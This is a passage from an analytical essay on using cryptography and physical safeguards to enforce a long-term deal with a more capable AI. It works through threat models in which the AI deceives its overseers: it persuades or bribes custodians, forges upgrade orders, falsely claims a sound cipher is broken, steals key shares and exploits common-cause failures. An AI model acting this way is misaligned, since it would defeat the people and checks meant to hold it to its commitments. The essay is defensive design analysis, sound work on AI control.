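The usual answer to this uncertainty is to make cryptography easy to replace. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends building systems that let people switch schemes quickly, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* quotes Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler, who measures readiness by how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommendations change.

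This is good advice for a bank, which wants to protect its data from outsiders and can trust its own staff to install the new scheme. But the parties to a deal are trying to bind each other, and anyone allowed to replace the cryptography may also be able to undo the deal.

If the deposit's program lets three custodians install a new signature scheme, it also lets them decide who controls the coins, because the new scheme comes with new public keys. An AI that wins over three custodians could have them install its own keys. If the old signatures have become easy to forge, the AI doesn't need the custodians, because it can forge the order to upgrade. The custodians would then be unable to prove who they are when they most need to. Requiring a separate, hash-based signature for upgrades would help, as long as the hash function remains secure.

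Once the AI has a copy of the encrypted archive, replacing the cipher doesn't help, because the custodians can re-encrypt only their own copies. To avoid this, the parties could agree that only the custodians hold the encrypted file. If the cipher began to look weak, the custodians could add a second layer of encryption without opening the archive, then destroy every copy that lacked the new layer. But they would have to guard the file as well as the shares for twenty years. If the AI copied the file even once before an upgrade, that upgrade and all later ones would be useless.

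Someone also has to create the key for the new layer. If that person withholds or loses it, an AI that has honoured the deal may never get its archive. The custodians could split the new key as they did the old one, but the AI would have to trust that they had done so. Upgrades that protect against a rise in c can therefore lower a in the keeping condition.

A sensible compromise is to allow upgrades that add a requirement and forbid those that remove one. For example, a release that needed three signatures of the old kind could be changed to also need three of the new kind. A corrupt upgrade could not hand the pledge to the AI, but it could still lock the AI out, for instance if the custodians installed new keys and then refused to sign.

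The AI might ask for a veto to prevent that. But an AI that has secretly broken the old scheme would veto the upgrade that would stop it. Without a veto, the AI has to trust the humans not to abuse their power to upgrade. I don't see a rule that fully protects both sides. The same difficulty arose with corrections to proof checkers.

The AI could also influence the choice of a new scheme. By the tenth year it may be the best cryptographer available, and people may ask for its advice. It could falsely claim that a sound cipher is broken and recommend one that it already knows how to break. The custodians could expose the false claim by asking the AI to decrypt a test file. They would have no similar test for the replacement, because the AI could pretend that it was unable to break it.

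### Planning for twenty years

Because later upgrades are awkward, the parties should put most of the protection in place on the first day. They can use 256-bit keys and encrypt the archive several times, with ciphers of different design and a separate random key for each layer. The AI then has to defeat every layer. If it had a method that broke the full stack while one cipher was sound, it could take any file encrypted with that cipher alone, add the other layers itself, and apply the method. This would break the cipher, contradicting the assumption that it was sound.

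Extra layers of encryption add little inconvenience for a file that nobody needs to open for twenty years. They help most if the ciphers have unrelated weaknesses, but a discovery that defeated one-way functions in general would break every layer at once.

The keeping condition shows how much of this risk the deal can bear. Let b be the chance that the AI can decrypt the archive by the time it decides whether to enter the region. If it can, it has the archive whether or not it keeps its promise. The chance that a promise-keeper gets the archive rises from a to a + (1 − a)b, and the chance that a promise-breaker gets it rises from c to c + (1 − c)b. Subtracting one from the other gives a new condition:

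**(1 − b) × (a − c) × V > G**

With the usual values, (a − c) × V is 90 and G is 60, so b must be below one third. If the chance of a break is the same in each of the twenty years, it must be below about 2% a year.

As with stolen shares, the AI will normally know before it crosses the border whether it can read the file. For the humans, b is the chance that they have lost their security without noticing.

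History is only a rough guide to the size of b. AES has been a standard since 2001, and no practical attack on the full cipher is public. SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, lasted 22 years before researchers produced two files with the same hash. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, went through several years of review before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. On this record, old symmetric ciphers look safer than new public-key schemes, and nothing published in 2026 contradicts that.

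But the attackers in that record were human, with some help from AI in the last year. A deal signed now would run until 2046. I expect several layers of well-studied symmetric encryption to hold for a few years against the AI systems of 2026. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating b for an AI of the 2040s, and no amount of testing today can provide one.

Splitting the key among the custodians does not add to this risk, because secret sharing does not rely on any problem being hard to compute. The encrypted file is the weak part because it uses a short key to protect a long archive.

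## Security that does not depend on the adversary's computing power

The humans could avoid this weakness by using a random key as long as the archive. With a 256-bit key, almost certainly only one key turns the encrypted file into readable records, and the AI might find a quick way to identify it. If the key is random and as long as the archive, every possible set of records of that length corresponds to some key, including records of events that never happened. An AI that tried every key would produce every possible archive of that length and have no way to tell which was real.

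Defenders of cryptographic enforcement can reply that some cryptography is secure however much the adversary can compute. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. It relies on the adversary lacking information rather than on a problem being hard to solve, and no amount of intelligence lets an AI deduce something from no evidence.

### The one-time pad

The simplest example is the one-time pad. The humans write the archive as a string of bits and generate an equally long string of random bits, the pad. The encrypted file has a 0 at each position where the two strings match and a 1 where they differ. Anyone with the pad can recover the archive by comparing the pad with the encrypted file in the same way.

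Suppose the file is 1011 and the pad is 0110, so the encrypted file is 1101. An AI that sees 1101 knows that the file could be 0000 if the pad is 1101, or 1111 if the pad is 0010. Each of the sixteen possible files goes with exactly one of the sixteen possible pads, and all the pads are equally likely, so 1101 gives the AI no reason to favour any file.

Claude Shannon set out the theory behind this in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every file m and every encrypted file e,

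**P(m | e) = P(m)**

The left side is the chance that the file is m, given that the adversary has seen e, and the right side is the chance before it saw e. An AI may already know a lot about what the archive contains, but it learns nothing more from the encrypted file except the archive's length.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible files. If there were fewer keys, an AI with unlimited computing power could try every key on the encrypted file and rule out any possible file that never appeared. No cipher can therefore give the humans the same guarantee with a shorter key.

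They also can't use the pad twice. If they encrypt two files with the same pad and the AI compares the encrypted versions bit by bit, the pad cancels out and the AI learns exactly where the two files differ. If it already knows one of them, it can read the other. Soviet intelligence reused some of its pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

In the archive deal, a properly used pad reduces b, the chance that the AI can decrypt the file by itself, to zero. The AI could keep its copy for a thousand years without getting any closer to reading it. To read the archive, it would have to get the pad from the custodians.

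### Splitting a secret among five custodians

The custodians can split the pad, or an ordinary short key, among themselves with the same kind of security. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a quadratic curve, and so on. The secret is the curve's height at x = 0, and each custodian gets its height at a different point.

Suppose the secret is 11, and the humans want any three custodians to be able to rebuild it. They do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. They pick two random numbers from 0 to 16, in this case 3 and 5, and use the curve

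**f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²**

| Custodian | f(x) before dividing by 17 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 15 |

The first three custodians rebuild the secret by calculating 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 14 = 11. This works for any quadratic curve s + ux + vx², because 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) equals

(3 − 3 + 1)s + (3 − 6 + 3)u + (3 − 12 + 9)v = s.

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Custodians 2, 4 and 5, for example, calculate 9 × 3 + 12 × 1 + 14 × 15 = 249, which also leaves a remainder of 11.

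Suppose the AI has stolen the first two shares, 2 and 3. It knows that the secret is 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 plus the third share, so the third share is the secret plus 3. A secret of 0 would make the third share 3, a secret of 11 would make it 14, and a secret of 16 would make it 2, because 19 divided by 17 leaves a remainder of 2. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one curve through the two stolen points. Since the humans chose the curve at random, all 17 values remain as likely as they were before the theft.

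The random choice of the multiplier of x² has to include zero. If the humans avoided zero since it seemed to make the curve too simple, the AI could rule out 1 as the secret, because the only curve that fits a secret of 1 is the straight line 1 + x.

For a real key, the humans would use a prime much larger than 17 or split the key into blocks and share each block separately. With five shares and a threshold of three, they can lose any two shares and still rebuild the key. An AI that has copies of two of the remaining shares learns nothing about the key from them.

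Shamir also shows how to replace the shares without changing the secret. The custodians could add to their shares the values of a new random curve that is zero at x = 0. If they add 2x + 7x², for example, the first three shares change from 2, 3 and 14 to 11, 1 and 15. The new shares still give the secret, because 3 × 11 − 3 × 1 + 15 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. But if the AI combines the first two old shares with the new third one, it gets 12 instead of 11.

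Over twenty years, an AI that copies one share in the third year, another in the ninth and a third in the fifteenth would get the key if the shares never changed. If the custodians replace the shares every year, the AI must copy three in the same year. However, every custodian has to erase her old share, and the others can't check that she has done so.

A custodian can also hand in a false share. If only three take part, the other two may not notice that they have rebuilt the wrong key. If all five take part and one lies, they can identify the liar, because only one quadratic curve passes through at least four of the five points. If two lie, they can still tell that something is wrong, but not always who is lying. The humans could also cheat the AI by handing out five shares that don't all fit one curve. Verifiable secret sharing adds checks that let the custodians confirm on the first day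 that their shares are consistent.

### Authenticating a message

A one-time pad keeps a message secret but doesn't protect it against changes. If an AI flips one bit of the encrypted message, the same bit is flipped in the decrypted message. An AI that knew which bit of a report recorded whether a breach had occurred could therefore change the answer from yes to no without knowing the pad.

Authentication codes prevent this. Suppose the monitoring station and the dead-man switch share two secret numbers, p and k, each chosen at random from 0 to 16. The station sends a message m along with a tag, (p × m + k) modulo 17. If p is 4, k is 9, and the all-clear is message 1, the tag is 13.

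An AI that intercepts this message learns that p + k leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. Seventeen pairs of p and k fit, one for each value of p. To forge message 2, the AI needs the remainder of 2p + k, which is the same as the remainder of 13 + p. All 17 values of p are still equally likely, so all 17 possible tags are too. The AI has a 1 in 17 chance of guessing the right one, and no calculation can improve those odds.

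Wegman and Carter's *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981) describes a practical way to authenticate messages that withstands an enemy with unlimited computing resources. The sender and receiver secretly choose a hash function from a large family, whereas the hash functions used to fingerprint files are fixed and public. An AI could still forge a message by guessing its authentication tag, but the designers can make the chance of this as small as they like by using longer tags.

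*Protecting Communications Against Forgery* (Bernstein, 2003) gives an example with 128-bit tags. The secret p is one of 2^128 values. The message determines a polynomial of degree at most one million, which the sender evaluates at p before adding k. A forged message and tag pass only if p is a root of a certain non-zero polynomial with at most a million roots, so each attempt has a chance of success below 2^−108. A forger who made a billion attempts a second for a million years would have less than a 2^−33 chance, or about one in nine billion, of succeeding even once.

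The sender can reuse p but needs a fresh k for every message. In the small example, using the same k for message 2 would produce the tag 0, and the difference between the two tags would reveal that p is 4. The dead-man switch needs 1,040 weekly all-clears over twenty years, so with Bernstein's numbers the station and the device must share about 17 kilobytes of random bits, which is about the size of a single hash-based signature.

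These tags can replace signatures only between parties that trust each other with the secret. Bernstein points out that anyone who can check a tag can also create one, which isn't true of signatures. A smart contract can't use the tags because it couldn't keep p and k secret. The tags also can't settle a dispute. If the custodians show the AI an authenticated report of a breach, the AI can't tell whether the station sent it or the custodians wrote it.

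### Hiding and fixing a value at the same time

The AI also wants to be sure that the humans will hand over the real archive rather than blank pages. The archive's published hash gives it that assurance, but also undermines the secrecy that a one-time pad provides. If the AI has used satellite pictures and other traces to narrow the archive down to a million candidates, it can hash each one and see which matches the published hash.

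The humans need a commitment scheme, in which one party fixes a value now and reveals it later. The scheme is hiding if the receiver can't learn the value early, and binding, in a technical sense, if the sender can't change it. Mayers, in *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible*, compares this to Alice writing a bit on paper, locking it in a safe, and giving Bob the safe but not the key.

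Two parties who only exchange ordinary messages can't have a commitment scheme that is both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding against unlimited computing power. To prove this, suppose Alice commits to 0, and let t be the full record of the messages between her and Bob.

1. If the scheme is perfectly hiding, t is exactly as likely when Alice commits to 1 as when she commits to 0.
2. So some random choices would have led an honest Alice to produce the same record t while committing to 1.
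3. With unlimited computing power, Alice can search through all possible random choices until she finds them.
4. She then claims to have committed to 1, and Bob has no grounds to object.

A perfectly hiding scheme is therefore not binding. If the scheme is perfectly binding, Alice can open each record in only one way, so Bob can find the bit by running the same search. Allowing a tiny chance of failure on each side doesn't solve the problem.

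The result is less damaging when one party is much more capable than the other, because the parties can choose which property to make unconditional. For the archive, the humans are the senders and the AI is the receiver, so the scheme should hide the archive perfectly, even though its binding then depends on the humans being unable to solve a hard problem. If the AI were the sender, for example to seal a prediction for people to check later, the scheme should be perfectly binding and only computationally hiding.

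This works only while the humans are worse at mathematics than the AI. By 2046 they might have another AI that could help them swap the file without changing the published commitment. If the first AI foresees this possibility, it will lower a, its estimate of the chance that it gets the archive if it keeps its promise.

### Why quantum messages don't help

Physicists hoped that quantum mechanics would make a fully secure two-party commitment possible. Bennett and Brassard proposed a scheme in 1984 and described a way to cheat it. Alice sends Bob a series of photons with random bit values, encoded in one polarisation basis to commit to 0 and another to commit to 1. Bob can't tell which basis she used. Later she announces the bit values, and Bob compares them with his measurements.

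To cheat, Alice prepares pairs of entangled photons, whose measurement results match whenever she and Bob measure them in the same basis. She sends Bob one photon from each pair and keeps the other. When she has to reveal her bit, she chooses its value, measures her photons in the corresponding basis, and gets the results she needs to convince him.

A more elaborate protocol was proposed in 1993, and Mayers recalls that it was generally accepted as unconditionally secure until a flaw was found in autumn 1995. Mayers then proved that a similar attack works in general, as did Lo and Chau (1996) independently in *Why quantum bit commitment and ideal quantum coin tossing are impossible*. No quantum bit commitment protocol can be arbitrarily close to both hiding and binding against cheaters with unlimited computing power and technology. Mayers allows an exception if both parties can trust the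 same device.

The proof extends the idea behind the entangled photons. A hiding commitment must leave Bob with almost the same quantum state whether Alice chose 0 or 1. A theorem about entangled states then implies that Alice can turn the combined state for 0 into one very close to the state for 1 by acting only on her own part. She postpones every measurement she can and decides at the end which bit to reveal.

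Lo and Chau note that the attack requires a quantum computer and the ability to store quantum signals for as long as necessary. Nobody has such equipment yet, but a superior adversary might build it. *A short impossibility proof of Quantum Bit Commitment* (2009) describes how Yuen and others had repeatedly challenged the theorem since 2000, arguing that the original proofs didn't cover every conceivable protocol. *Security of quantum bit string commitment depends on the information measure* (Buhrman, Christandl and colleagues, 2006) treats the impossibility as known for protocols that don't use relativity, and studies how far two parties can limit each other's cheating when they commit to a long string of bits.

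The 1993 protocol also shows a risk of relying on proofs of unconditional security. Such a proof protects against future algorithms, but not against an error in the proof itself, which a better mathematician may be the first to find. This risk is very small for the one-time pad and Shamir's scheme, because their proofs are short enough for many people to check every step.

### How many participants must be honest

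If both sides trusted the same third party, the humans could give her the archive, and she could do the check that the two opponents can't do between themselves. Joint computation is meant to get the same result from a group in which nobody has to trust any particular member. Each participant supplies a secret input, and together they calculate an answer without revealing anything about the inputs beyond what the answer itself reveals.

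Suppose the five custodians want to vote by secret ballot on whether the AI has broken its promise. Each writes 1 for yes or 0 for no, splits that number into five shares with Shamir's scheme, keeps one share, and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the five shares she holds and announces the sum. The announced sums lie on a curve whose height at zero is the total number of yes votes. The AI could learn the result, but it couldn't tell whether a bribed custodian had voted as agreed unless the total revealed her vote.

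Adding votes is easy, but a dishonest custodian could enter a vote of 5 instead of 1. The others can confirm that a vote v is 0 or 1 by checking that v × (1 − v) is zero, which requires multiplication. Multiplying two quadratic curves gives a curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine. If two custodians refuse to cooperate, the other three don't have enough points to rebuild the product directly, so the protocol needs extra steps.

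Researchers know exactly how many dishonest participants such protocols can tolerate without a hardness assumption. If every pair can communicate privately, more than two thirds of the participants must be honest to guarantee that every joint computation works without error. Rabin and Ben-Or show in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* that a simple majority is enough if everyone can also broadcast, meaning send a message that all participants are certain to receive in the same form. Their protocol has a small chance of failure. With five custodians, the first threshold allows one dishonest member and the second allows two.

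General protocols need an honest majority because unconditionally secure commitment between two parties is impossible. If a protocol for six custodians remained secure whichever three were dishonest, Alice could play three of the custodians and Bob the other three, and the two of them would have such a commitment.

"Honest" here means that a participant follows the protocol and keeps her secrets. The theorems' guarantees depend on how many participants are dishonest, regardless of how the AI won them over. They hold against an AI of any intelligence that controls two custodians, but not against a much less capable one that has bribed four.

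### Limits set by physics

Other schemes escape the impossibility results by assuming that the adversary can't do something physical. Kent (2011), in *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment by Transmitting Measurement Outcomes*, uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. Bob sends Alice a series of photons in random quantum states known only to him.
2. Alice measures all of them in one way to commit to 0 or in another way to commit to 1.
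3. She immediately sends the results, in encrypted form, to two agents at distant sites.
4. At an agreed time, each agent gives the results to one of Bob's agents nearby. Bob accepts if the two sets match each other and fit the photons he sent.

Alice can't delay choosing her bit, because both agents must have the same results on time and no later signal could reach both of them. She also can't send each agent a copy of the unmeasured photons, because no one can copy an unknown quantum state. Mayers had claimed that his theorem covered schemes based on relativity, but *Experimental unconditionally secure bit commitment* (2013) explains that the earlier proofs don't apply to newer protocols that combine relativity with quantum mechanics. The general attack requires Alice to act on everything she holds, but here she has to split it between places that can't communicate in time.

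The scheme works in practice. *Relativistic quantum cryptography* (2015) describes an experiment by Lunghi, Kaniewski and colleagues, and mentions an independent one by Liu, Cao and colleagues. The scheme's main drawback for a long deal is that its commitments are too short. Light could cross the Earth's diameter in about 42 milliseconds, so a commitment based on one exchange between sites on Earth expires almost immediately. Other relativistic schemes last longer because the agents keep exchanging messages, and physicists in Switzerland sustained one for 24 hours in 2016. If two sites were 10,000 kilometres apart and each round had to finish before light could travel between them, a twenty-year commitment would take about 19 billion rounds.

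Bob also has to know where his own agents are and what time it is. An AI that could shift their clocks or take over one of their sites could make a late answer appear to be on time. The speed of light limit is probably as reliable as an assumption can be, but the protocol also depends on guarded sites and accurate clocks.

Bounded-storage schemes assume instead that the adversary has limited memory. For example, a satellite broadcasts random bits faster than anyone can record them all. Two allies use a short shared secret to choose which bits to keep as their pad. An adversary who later learns the secret can't recover the pad, because the bits it failed to record no longer exist. The assumption has to hold only during the broadcast, so later growth in computing power or memory doesn't matter.

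Limits on classical memory are a weak basis for security against an AI with data centres. A broadcast at a terabit per second for a day produces about 11 petabytes, which would fit on 540 disks of 20 terabytes each. Limits on quantum memory are more promising today, because stored quantum states decay quickly and the attacks that Lo and Chau describe depend on storing them. Two parties could therefore make a commitment now that a future AI couldn't undo with better quantum memory, provided that nobody secretly has such a memory while they make it.

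Quantum key distribution helps two allies agree on a secret key while an AI listens in. One sends photons in random states, and the other measures them. If the AI measures the photons on the way, it disturbs some of them, so the allies compare a sample of their results and abandon the attempt if they find too many errors. They must also authenticate their ordinary messages, or the AI could impersonate each of them to the other. They can do this with Wegman and Carter's method if they already share a short secret.

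The security proof for quantum key distribution describes ideal equipment, and real devices can behave differently. In 2010, researchers showed that they could blind the detectors in two commercial systems with bright light, control what the detectors registered, and copy the key without causing the errors that normally reveal an eavesdropper. Manufacturers can correct a known flaw, but an AI that is better at manipulating physical systems may find others. Device-independent versions require less trust in the equipment because they test its quantum behaviour directly, but they still assume that the devices don't secretly transmit the key.

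| Scheme | Physical premise | How a superior adversary might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic commitment | Signals can't outrun light, and the receiver's sites and clocks are secure | Take over a site or alter its clock |
| Bounded storage | The adversary can't record the whole broadcast | Build more memory beforehand |
| Bounded quantum storage | The adversary can't preserve enough quantum states during the protocol | Develop a better quantum memory in secret |
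| Quantum key distribution | Quantum mechanics holds, and the devices work as described | Exploit a device that leaks or misreports |

Couriers are a simpler way to distribute keys for the archive. If the archive fills a petabyte, a quantum link producing a million key bits a second would need about 250 years to deliver a pad of that size. The same link could deliver all the random bits for the weekly all-clears in under a second.

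### Custody, randomness and action

The reply succeeds where it applies, because with a one-time pad, Shamir's scheme and unconditional authentication, no mathematical discovery can raise c, the chance that an AI captures the archive if it breaks its promise. Even an AI that could break every cipher in everyday use would have to steal at least three shares, win over custodians, or find a mistake in how people used the pad.

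These tools hide information and show where it came from, but they don't make anyone act on it. Three honest custodians may still lack the nerve to destroy their shares, and a correct tag shows that the monitoring station sent the all-clear, not that the region is empty. Similarly, the AI could use a cryptographic commitment to seal the sentence "I will stay out of the region" so that nobody could ever alter it, and still send in its machines.

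The pad also makes custody harder. Each share in Shamir's scheme is as long as the secret, so a petabyte pad would give every custodian fifty 20-terabyte disks instead of a key that fits on a slip of paper. If the AI crossed the border, a custodian would need about 22 hours to overwrite her disks, even with all fifty running at once at 250 megabytes a second each. Shredding them would be quicker but would require a suitable machine on site. She could encrypt the disks in advance and erase only a short key, but an AI that seized them could then attack the cipher.

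A pad can therefore weaken the deal overall. Suppose an ordinary cipher has a 20% chance of failing and the other numbers are unchanged. The left side of the keeping condition is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, which exceeds the AI's gain of 60. A pad removes the 20% risk, but if lost disks lower a from 0.95 to 0.85 and easier thefts raise c from 0.05 to 0.15, the left side is 0.7 × 100 = 70, slightly less than with the cipher.

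It would make more sense to use a pad only for the most valuable part of the archive. A gigabyte of text fits on a memory card that a custodian can easily hide and quickly burn. The humans could protect the rest with several layers of ordinary encryption.

They would also need truly random bits. If a program expands a 256-bit seed into a petabyte of apparently random data, the AI only has to find the seed, so the security again depends on the AI's computing power. Testing the output can't show whether the bits are truly random, because a good generator's output passes every practical test. If the AI had influenced the design of the chip that produced the bits, it might know the whole pad from the start. This is a realistic concern, since NIST withdrew a standard random-number generator in 2014 after reports that the NSA had planted a back door in it.

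People can produce a 256-bit key with a hundred rolls of a die, but a petabyte pad would take about three quadrillion rolls. For larger amounts, they can take bits from several sources and combine them the way they combine a file with a pad. The result is random as long as at least one source is random, secret and independent of the others. The AI would then have to compromise every source, so it helps to choose sources with different makers, designs and operators.

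## Spreading keys and checks across many places and people

The same reasoning can apply to the whole deal. An AI may be able to break into any one safe, deceive any one sensor or win over any one person. But if it must defeat several safeguards in different places to break the deal, its task looks much harder. How much harder depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

### Thefts and losses

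Suppose, for illustration, that over the twenty years the AI has a 10% chance of stealing each custodian's share, each custodian has a 10% chance of losing hers (for example, to a fire or disk failure), and all these events are independent.

An AI that breaks its promise gets the archive if it steals at least three shares. The chance that it steals three particular shares and no others is 0.1³ × 0.9², and there are ten ways to pick three custodians out of five. Adding the chances that it steals exactly four shares or all five gives

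**10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856**

or about 0.86%. An AI that keeps its promise goes unpaid if the custodians lose at least three shares, which has the same probability. So c is about 0.009, a is about 0.991, and a − c is 0.983.

With a threshold of four, the chance of capture drops to 0.05%. But losing two shares is now enough to lock out an honest AI, which happens 8.1% of the time. The stricter threshold therefore does more harm than good against such a weak thief, reducing a − c to 0.918.

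The table keeps the chance of loss at 10% per share, V at 100 and G at 60.

| Threshold | Chance of theft per share | a | c | (a − c) × V | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10% | 0.991 | 0.009 | 98 | Yes |
| Four | 10% | 0.919 | 0.0005 | 92 | Yes |
| Three | 10%, plus a 5% chance of one event that exposes every share | 0.991 | 0.058 | 93 | Yes |
| Three | 50% | 0.991 | 0.5 | 49 | No |
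| Four | 50% | 0.919 | 0.188 | 73 | Yes |

The stricter threshold of four shares is better once the AI's chance of stealing each share passes about 23%. The parties have to choose a threshold on the first day, without knowing how well the AI will be able to steal shares in the fifteenth year. That favours four, because people have more control over losses than over the AI's skill. If careful storage halved the chance of loss to 5% per share, an honest AI would go unpaid only 2.3% of the time.

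### One cause, several failures

Engineers call a single event that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure. A 5% chance of such an event raises c from 0.86% to 5.8%, and adding custodians barely lowers it. With nine custodians and a threshold of five, independent thefts would expose the key only 0.09% of the time, but c would still be about 5.1%.

The danger can be missing from any one custodian's record. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI never learns to steal shares, and a 20% chance that it becomes able to steal each one half the time. The average chance of theft is still 10% per share, but c is now 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, nearly twelve times what it would be if the thefts were independent. An AI that had learned to steal shares would know that it could, so the promise would no longer restrain it.

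Accidents seldom strike five distant buildings at once, but an adversary can search for whatever the five have in common. They may use the same chip, operating system, or supplier. If they rely on the same satellite company for information about the region, one false image could cause errors at all five.

Secure chips have already caused a failure of this kind. Two blockchain services, Secret Network and Crust, had many operators but relied on attestation from one kind of chip to confirm that an operator of one computer couldn't tamper with other users' data. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) explains that the WireTap attack on the underlying Intel technology let any untrusted user present valid attestations.

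Counting participants can therefore give a false sense of safety. Allen and colleagues describe many cryptocurrency projects as "decentralized in name only". They also report that trusted computing, which mostly means secure chips, now helps build nearly half of Ethereum's blocks. A flaw in those chips could affect much of a system that appears to be spread among thousands of independent machines.

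### One persuader, five custodians

If an AI can talk to all five custodians and is persuasive enough, it can use the same skill to win over each of them, even if they use different chips and safes.

AISI, which ran the simulated break-ins, also worked with the University of Oxford to test how persuasive current models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

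The AI models moved people's opinions further than every group of humans did:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 8.2 |
| The 87 best from a tournament of 1,154 people | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

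The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

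When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No persuader, AI or human, had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

None of this shows that an AI could talk a custodian into surrendering a key. The participants were volunteers who had no secret to guard, no duty to break and no colleagues watching them, and the most they could give away was £1. The persuaders were strangers who communicated only by text and couldn't offer bribes or make threats. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach its target. But an AI with twenty years and only five targets could study each one closely, approach them through people they trust, and try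 again after every failure.

The results bear more directly on the custodians' judgement than on their loyalty. Whether an upstream dam counts as a breach is a matter of opinion, like the policy questions in the experiments. An AI could present the custodians with a great many claims that the dam isn't a breach, and they might be unable to identify the false ones.

Choosing custodians from different backgrounds may not help much either. The AI was more persuasive than human persuaders on all ten policy issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants, so a custodian's politics or education is a poor guide to whether she would resist.

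The experiments suggest two precautions. The deal could restrict the AI to short, slow messages, which would remove its advantage over skilled humans, though skilled humans are persuasive too. The custodians could also keep their shares in safes that open only after a several-month delay, so that the effect of a single conversation has time to fade. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this yet. The delay should apply only to taking a share out, because a custodian who learns of a breach needs to be able to destroy her share at once.

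### Lessons from nuclear weapons

People who guard nuclear weapons have long had to assume that a colleague might betray them. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its controls, and each person present must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other. In American missile control centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

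Custodians could also work in pairs, with each share split between two people. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of winning over any one person, and people decide independently. It would get at least three shares nearly 6% of the time with single custodians, but only 0.06% of the time with pairs. However, a pair loses its share if either member loses their half. If each person has a 10% chance of loss, an honest AI would go unpaid about 5% of the time with pairs, compared with 0.86% with single custodians.

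In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links. A crew can't arm a locked weapon without a code from higher command, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The lock prevents a thief or a rogue officer from using the weapon immediately. It offers less protection against someone who can dismantle the weapon in a laboratory, so it works best if guards recover the weapon quickly. If an AI seized a device from someone entrusted with a key, it might have the laboratory it needed to take the device apart, and people might be unable to recover the device.

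People can also defeat a lock they find inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the code needed to launch Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, but the US Air Force denied it.

Warhead inspection addresses a different difficulty, which is how to check an object without learning its secrets. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An inspector wants to know whether an object is a real warhead, and its owner doesn't want to reveal the design:

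1. Both sides agree on one genuine warhead as a reference.
2. Neutrons shone through a warhead produce a pattern in a bank of detectors. The owner secretly loads two banks in advance with the reverse of the genuine pattern. At a spot where a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through, for example, he loads a count of 700.
3. The inspector chooses at random which bank goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object.
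4. If the object is genuine, every spot ends at about 1,000, and the inspector sees only a uniform field.

A fake that let 450 neutrons through at that spot would produce a count of 1,150, far outside the random variation of about 32. The owner could load one bank of detectors to suit the fake, but the inspector would have a 50% chance of putting that bank behind the reference, where the mismatch would show. The owner's chance of escaping detection through ten independent rounds would be 1 in 1,024. The detectors contain no electronics, which leaves fewer places to hide a trick.

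People could use a similar procedure to confirm that a sealed machine in the AI's data centre matches an agreed one, without learning how the machine works. The method works only if the agreed machine is genuine, and it can't detect machines the AI keeps elsewhere.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A custodian's device can be made to protect its share even when she isn't there. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes between enclosures that show evidence of tampering and enclosures that respond to it.

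Seals and cameras show that somebody has opened a box. This is useful in a data centre with thousands of chips, because an owner who tampered with a large fraction of them would probably get caught, even if a skilled attacker could defeat any single seal. The archive lacks that advantage because the AI needs only three shares, and an inspector who finds a broken seal a week later can't undo the copying.

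An enclosure that responds to tampering typically has a mesh of fine wires in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which triggers a circuit that erases the stored secrets within milliseconds. Other sensors detect heat, radiation, lasers and sudden voltage changes, and a battery keeps everything running if someone cuts the power. Another design derives the key from physical irregularities in the wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but it can take seconds to derive the key, so it may also need faster sensors.

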